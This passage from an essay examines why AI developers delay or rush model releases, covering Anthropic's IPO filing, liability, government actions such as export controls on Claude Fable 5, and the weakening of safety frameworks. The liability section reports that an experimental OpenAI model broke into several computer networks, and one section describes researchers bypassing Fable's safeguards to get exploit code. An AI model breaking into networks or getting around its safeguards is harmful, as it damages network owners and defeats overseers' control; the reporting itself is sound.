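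The example leaves out the people who would have used the model during those two months. Some of them would have written software faster, repaired security flaws or got useful medical advice. If the delay cost users $3 billion in benefits beyond what they would have paid, the net gain to society would fall from $8 billion to $5 billion, and a cost of $8 billion would eliminate it. On the other hand, some of the $2 billion the firm loses might go to a competitor, and that part would not be a loss to society as a whole.

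If another company is about to release a similar model, the accident may happen even if the first firm waits. Suppose waiting then cuts the chance of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving to society is $1 billion, which is less than the delay costs the firm. This can be a sound reason to release, but every company in the race can point to its rivals in the same way. If they all waited, the chance of an accident might fall much more.

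Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework normally decide whether a plan to develop or deploy a model is adequate, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). But when the plan relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other AI systems already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company.

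### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's account of competition in the filing is close to the race model. EconoTimes reports that the company warned that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as unwilling to slow down alone, apart from some steps such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also thinks it played down the dangers and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety to look more like a normal business.

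A prospectus is a slanted source. Companies list every risk a shareholder might later sue over, so a warning that safety "may" reduce revenue does not show that it has. They also want to sell shares, so they have a reason to sound competitive.

The filing does describe one actual delay. Anthropic postponed pre-training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. This shows that a leading company will accept a delay of that length in the middle of a race. But protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's investment, so the company had a commercial reason for this delay that it would not have had for a precaution that mostly benefited strangers.

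According to Sharma, a team at Anthropic examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and its assessment may lead the company to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Sharma asks whether the people who can order a delay could enforce it against a chief executive who has promised customers delivery and expects a shortfall in the quarter's revenue.

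Public shareholders have little power to force Anthropic to deploy a system. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors duties beyond profit, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The founders could therefore accept a costly delay without fear that investors would replace them. They would still have to compete for customers, as any owners would.

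EconoTimes reports that on 19 November 2026, the day the shares began trading, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to let business or political pressure set the pace of development. The shares opened 34% above the offer price. The promise evidently didn't deter investors, though we can't tell from one morning's trading whether they approved of it or just didn't expect it to cost much.

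### Accounts from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement on the automation of AI research. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing progress. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

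Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement, called this a giant collective action problem in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, because everyone might prefer a slower pace but nobody wants to go first.

The signatories know the pressure at first hand, and several run the companies concerned, so their statement is good evidence of how leaders see their situation. It is weaker evidence that they have no choice, because blaming competition also gives them an excuse not to slow down on their own. The statement is also limited to the pace of AI research, and a company could delay a release without slowing its research.

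Two months later, on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies went further and endorsed a slower pace of development, putting safety ahead of growth even at a cost, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but listed obstacles including competition, the profit motive and the US government's wish to stay ahead of China. OpenAI did postpone its stock market listing while it continued its safety work, temporarily giving up a chance to raise money.

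Some employees doubt that this resolve will last. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. Staff with direct knowledge of what release would mean said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Some people want to deploy future models only internally, and others want to stop training new ones.

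A spokesperson for OpenAI said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security.

Mills's sources were anonymous and mostly described a fear about future decisions. At the time of her report, the companies were holding the models back. The dispute also shows that employees can push against release as well as for it. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors it could suffer low morale and departures if staff come to feel it is not living up to its values. Skilled researchers can easily find work at a rival, so a company that ignores them may lose the lead it hoped to protect by releasing quickly.

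### Liability

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which brings its interests closer to society's. Investigations by US states can lead to such lawsuits. A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI over an incident in July 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition alleges that an experimental OpenAI model, running without adequate safeguards or oversight, broke into several computer networks, including one belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company.

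Alabama went further in August and issued a subpoena, which the state's Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information, which can support a later lawsuit.

Mills lists the break-in among the incidents that unreleased models caused. A company can therefore face legal trouble even if it keeps a model internal, and the threat of a lawsuit is a reason for care at every stage. Lawsuits over released products have already begun. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state accused the company of ignoring safety warnings and claimed negligence and breach of product liability law.

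Liability works less well for the largest accidents, because nobody can collect more than a company and its insurers can pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The law on agents is also unsettled. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes Anthropic's warnings that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. A company that doubts a court would trace the harm to its model will give less weight to the damages it might owe.

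Disclosure rules don't fill the gap either. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at great length about the risks to its investors and little about the risks to everyone else. He argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. In the cost-of-delay example, the existing prospectus covers the firm's $50 billion, and the second would cover the other $950 billion.

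### Customers and reputation

Business customers can punish a careless company much faster than a court can. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one would hurt. Nearly half its revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Customers who buy through these marketplaces may find it fairly easy to switch suppliers. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when a supplier's protections change and, where possible, for the right to end the contract.

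The same customers can push for early release. They may have planned their own products around a promised model, and may try a competitor's if the supplier withholds it. Customers care mainly about failures that affect them. A hospital wants an AI that does not leak its records, but it has little commercial reason to ask whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

Enforcing safeguards can directly reduce sales. Anthropic estimated that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Stricter checks on new customers would have eliminated some of this revenue and probably turned away some honest customers too.

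A good reputation is most valuable when the public refuses to accept failures. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, said that people judge airlines by whether they are on time and have not crashed. He added that people do not tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. While this remains true, an AI company loses less from an accident than an airline would, and gains less by avoiding one.

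### When caution pays

A company has a commercial reason to wait if the reduction in the risk of an accident, multiplied by what the company itself would lose in one, is greater than the cost of the delay. In the example, testing cuts the risk by one percentage point and costs $2 billion, so the company has a commercial reason to wait if an accident would cost it more than $200 billion.

| What the company would lose in an accident | Expected saving from waiting | Decision on money alone |
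|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, or 5% of the damage | $0.5 billion | Release |
| $131 billion, all the money Anthropic had on hand | $1.3 billion | Release |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | Either |
| $1.5 trillion, the whole value of a company that size | $15 billion | Wait |

The last row uses the low end of the valuations that Nolan reported for Anthropic before its listing. If an accident would destroy a company that valuable, its owners have a strong reason to be careful, even if they don't care about anyone else. So the assumption that a firm bears only 5% of the damage fits accidents that the firm survives or that nobody can trace to it.

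But a high valuation also makes delay more expensive. Investors who pay $1.5 trillion for a company are paying mostly for expected future profits, which depend on its keeping up with rivals. If a two-month delay lowered the valuation by 1%, the owners would lose $15 billion, which would cancel out the saving in the last row.

A company is most likely to delay deployment for commercial reasons when an accident would be quick, easy to trace and ruinous for the company, or when it would mainly hurt paying customers. It is also more likely to wait if the delay is short and it has a comfortable lead. It is least likely to wait when the harm would come slowly or fall on strangers, or when a rival is only weeks behind. Many of the worst forms of misuse give a company little commercial reason to wait, because attackers can hide which model they used and the victims may never have been the company's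 customers.

Companies can make it easier to delay a launch by planning for that possibility early. Sharma recommends that boards work out the effects of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including which computing bills would continue, what the company owes its customers and how the delay would affect pay. A board that has set aside money for a delay can order one without causing a financial crisis, though a rival might still use those 90 days to get ahead.

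## Government pressure on release

Governments also influence when and how AI companies release their models. They want powerful models early and with few limits because they are customers and compete with other states, but as regulators they sometimes want companies to hold the same models back. In March 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to lift restrictions on how the military could use its models. In June, the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over a gap in their safeguards.

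### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations over the military's use of Claude, the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

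The talks failed after several months. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier that endangers national security. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, and President Trump banned its products throughout the government. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

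Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. Weinger (2026) reports in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation on 27 August. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Kelley (2026) adds in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

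On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had acted reasonably, and rejected the claim of retaliation. He took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

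The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon had sufficient grounds and left open whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Hegseth has reason to worry, because a refusal that would only annoy a chatbot user could get soldiers killed. But, as Anthropic argued, a model that might stop working without warning is also a poor choice for controlling a weapon.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). When a government has several suppliers, a company that refuses its terms may lose the business to a competitor without preventing the use it objects to.

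### Early access for the government

The government also wanted to evaluate new models before their release. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, coordinates the testing.

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. According to BGR's *Artificial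 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

The process is hard for outsiders to judge. In September a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump to ask the administration to publish the framework, which it had kept confidential (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework did not yet exist in June, so officials had no agreed procedure when the first models of concern arrived.

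### Export controls on Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

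The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had argued in June that if the government recalled models over such narrow findings, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

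A senior official gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards in general, because someone might find a broader bypass, which Anthropic expects to happen eventually.

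The legal basis was unusual because export-control law normally governs the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreigners. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item.

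Mayer Brown identifies two new steps in the Commerce Department's reasoning. The department treated an AI model as a controlled technology separate from its weights or source code. It also treated answering a foreigner's request over the internet as an export, although three advisory opinions it issued between 2009 and 2014 suggested otherwise. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had it already. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

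The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that his department could reimpose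 the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### The restriction of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

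OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies that the government had approved. It had been showing officials the model for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal process, partly because the process kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. After further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

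| Model | Legal basis | How long the restriction lasted | Who had access meanwhile | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export-control order | 19 days | No customers | A new classifier and commitments to the government |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same order | 14 days for selected US organisations, longer for others | No customers until 26 June, then the selected organisations | A partial exemption, then the end of the controls |
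| GPT-5.6 | None, only a request | 13 days | About 20 approved companies at first | Government testing and meetings |

How free OpenAI was to refuse is debatable. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing at the end of June that the Commerce Department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable. A company could reasonably conclude that ignoring a request would be risky. However, OpenAI was already discussing the release with officials before Anthropic received its order, so fear of a similar order can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation.

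### When a model comes out, and on what terms

A government can change when a model is released, who gets access to it, or what restrictions apply to its use. Access and restrictions can matter more for security than the release date, though news coverage tends to focus on the date.

The Pentagon dispute was about what the military could use Claude for, not when Claude would be released. If Anthropic had agreed to the demand, the public could still have used the same version of Claude from the same day. But the military could have connected Claude to weapons that act without human approval, so a mistake by the model could have done far more damage.

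The Fable delay lasted less than three weeks, but the new classifier stayed in place. Most of the lasting change in security came from the classifier and the reporting commitments. Anthropic could have added both while the model was still on sale, although attackers could have used the bypass in the meantime.

For two weeks, limiting GPT-5.6 to 20 companies reduced the number of people who could misuse it. It also gave OpenAI time to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. How much such a restriction helps depends on which companies get access. If the first users maintain widely used software or run power grids, they can repair flaws before attackers get the model. The same delay protects the public much less if officials choose companies for their political connections.

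Nationality was a crude way to decide who should have access to Fable. The order covered a Canadian employee of a legal technology firm, but not an American criminal. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal deployment as well as sales. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

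Early access for governments can also increase the risk of theft, because more people handle a model before its release. The June executive order calls for protections against cyberattacks and untrustworthy insiders during government testing. Military use may add further risk. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a company that deploys its model on one will probably have to install a copy of the weights there, and may find it harder to monitor what users do with the model. The public release date would not reflect any of these risks.

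### The argument from competition with China

Many opponents of delays argue that waiting would let China catch up with the United States. Trump's June order describes the goal as "global AI dominance", and Axios reports that increasingly capable Chinese open models add to the pressure on American companies to release quickly. People who make this argument assume that the American lead is small, that holding back a model would lose it, and that losing it would be worse than the risks of a hurried release.

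As of late 2026, the best Chinese models with published weights are some months behind the best public American ones. The true lead is harder to measure because companies in both countries may have better models that they have not released. The lead also varies by task. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable on Amazon's exploit, but that test was too easy to measure the lead well, since Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, also matched Fable. Anthropic says that Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

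If a company stops training new models while its rivals continue, it loses roughly a month of its lead for each month it waits. Delaying only the release shortens the lead by less, because the company's own researchers can usually keep using the finished model. If the lead were six months and shrank by a full day for each day of delay, the 19 days that Fable was unavailable would have used up about a tenth of it. The real loss was probably smaller, although lost sales leave less money for research and the order also kept foreign employees from using the model.

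Delaying a public release might even preserve some of the developer's lead, since competitors can't copy or distil a model that stays internal. A lead also gives the developer time to take precautions, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but only if the developer is willing to give up some of that lead.

The argument for rushing a release is strongest when the United States leads by only a few weeks, because even a short pause could then let a rival overtake it. But rushing would preserve such a narrow lead only briefly. Supporters would have to show that being a few weeks ahead brings some lasting advantage, such as a chance to repair the country's most important computer systems first.

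A hurried release can make theft easier if the company puts the weights on more servers before it has secured them. Theft could cost far more of the lead than a pause would, because the thief gets a finished model at once. Suppose again that the lead is six months and that theft would eliminate it. If hurrying carries a 40% chance of theft, the expected lead is

0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months.

If the company waits a month to improve its security and halves the chance of theft, the expected lead is

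0.8 × 5 = 4 months.

So waiting is better, even for someone who cares only about staying ahead. Hurrying is better if theft is unlikely even without the delay. At a 10% chance of theft, hurrying gives an expected lead of 5.4 months, while waiting a month gives at most 5 months, even with perfect security. Under these assumptions, a month's delay can increase the expected lead only if the chance of theft without it is above one in six. Nobody knows the real chance, and the calculation assumes that each month of waiting shortens the lead by a full month, which is probably too pessimistic if only the release is delayed.

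Competition with China is also a better argument for giving models to the armed forces and people who protect computer networks than for selling them to everyone. Those groups can get access through a limited release. A public release brings in more revenue and spreads the economic benefits more widely, but it gives Chinese companies and intelligence services an easy way to study the model.

### The White House accord

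On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six US companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

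The accord is voluntary. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

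The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether the company is complying.

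These commitments don't allow the government to stop a release. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one in December, release a new model in January and receive the audit months later. It could also release a model before its minimum standards take effect. A board might decide to wait because of an auditor's findings, but the decision would still belong to the company.

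The June executive order does not give the government that power either. It states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. However, this wording limits only that section, and Commerce based its order to Anthropic on export-control law. Export controls are the only measure in 2026 that forced a company to withdraw a released model, and Lutnick has reserved the right to use them again. They are imprecise and aimed at foreign access, and a court might decide that they do not cover AI models used over the internet.

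A supply chain designation can make a company's policies very expensive, but the company can still sell its models to the public. A request like the one to OpenAI works only if the company agrees. If a model complies with export-control rules, whether a failed safety test delays its release still depends mainly on the developer's own rules and whether its managers follow them.

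## How precautions are relaxed step by step

A developer's rules on testing and release can weaken over several years even if nobody decides to take more risk. Each change may be small, and the people who make it usually have a sensible reason. Jens Rasmussen and Diane Vaughan, who studied accidents in industry and spaceflight, explained how a series of such changes can use up an organisation's margin of safety.

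### Drift towards an accident

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen pictured everyday work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond the first, costs are so high that the organisation goes bankrupt. Beyond the second, the workload is more than the staff can keep up with. Beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

Managers look for savings and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People notice costs and workload every day, but they rarely know how close they are to an accident. Rasmussen therefore expected work to drift towards the boundary unless something countered these pressures, such as a safety campaign.

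Backup safeguards can hide how far precautions have been relaxed. Suppose three teams each run an independent safeguard that stops 90% of dangerous failures. The chance that a failure gets past all three is 0.1^3, or 1 in 1,000. If every team lets its safeguard slip to 80%, the chance rises eightfold, to 0.2^3, or 8 in 1,000. Each team knows only that its own safeguard is slightly worse, and may assume the other two will make up for it.

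Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past two rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

According to the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings, but it did so on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, decided that the damage was tolerable and that the second ring would hold if the first one failed, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. Vaughan found that this sequence repeated itself for years:

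1. A sign of danger appeared.
2. Officials formally acknowledged it.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

Engineers then treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable, and they compared new damage with earlier damage instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

On the evening before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They had little data to prove the danger, and after NASA managers challenged them, their own managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed procedures under which damaged O-rings had come to be accepted as normal, and had not knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

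The shuttle's safety record before the Challenger disaster was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would be about a 38% chance (0.96^24) of completing the first 24 safely.

Both theories explain accidents after the fact, when drift is easy to see. But organisations often relax rules without a disaster, and some of those rules were mistaken. A list of rules that an AI company has relaxed therefore does not establish that it is drifting towards an accident.

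### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the 2025 model o3. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

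A few days later OpenAI revised its safety framework, and The Decoder linked the revision to the reports of shorter reviews. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it was building automated tests that could keep up. It also planned to continue slower studies led by experts.

Automation could make up for the lost time only if it sped up testing a great deal. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a certain dangerous capability each day, and need two months on average. They would have a 95% chance of finding it in six months but only an 11% chance in a week. If automation made the search ten times faster, the chance of finding it in a week would rise to about 68%. To match the six-month test, the search would have to be about 26 times faster.

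The periods known from 2026 are hard to compare with these because they cover different activities, so they don't establish whether full safety testing has become shorter since 2025. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before its limited release. OpenAI took two weeks to go from preliminary evidence that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability to a firm conclusion. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting employees use it, and later gave the model wider permissions.

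Faster releases can also make a test less useful even if the company does not shorten it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### Which insiders count

A safety framework sets out which safeguards a company requires at each level of AI capability. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent most attackers from stealing the weights of models that could, for example, help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

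In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised controls against "most insider risk", with an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May, version 2.2 narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk", defined as the risk from insiders who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process model weights. The standard therefore stopped covering employees who had such access or could request it, even though they were best placed to steal the weights.

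Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard, as it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The weapons risk arises when large numbers of people can use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that only a few employees might be able to steal the weights. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but a single thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

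### When a rival is less careful

Before April 2025, OpenAI's rule was not to release any model above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Under the revised *Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability if it could significantly increase existing dangers and Critical capability if it could create new ones. OpenAI may release a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, found the new structure more sensible but the commitment weak, because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

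OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its requirements for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model that has that capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

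These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they set no fixed minimum. If a competitor blocked 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 99% to blocking 60% and still be more careful than that competitor. The condition on overall risk should rule out such a large cut, but it is hard to apply when attackers can choose among several models. If ten models without safeguards are already on the market, an eleventh adds little danger. Every company can make this argument, as it can when deciding whether to delay a release.

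Competitors also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that reviews safeguards before release, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI can therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because competitors' models have already raised the risk, and the framework does not apply the clause's conditions to these decisions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

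Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under version 2.2 of the policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

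Such promises were common. In December 2025 the research organisation METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic's framework had both.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the promise on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

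Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

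The promise that applies when a developer has a clear lead resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team is as careful as its lead allows. But neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and obtain an outside review in some cases. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. Under the same version, it must give the completely unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff. Anthropic explained that some information had become too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

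### Whether pausing alone would help

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

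Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the new version. It had found the capability thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the results weren't enough to show that they were dangerous. Anthropic also said that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that no company could meet the most demanding requirements alone. RAND, for instance, calls its highest security standard "currently not possible".

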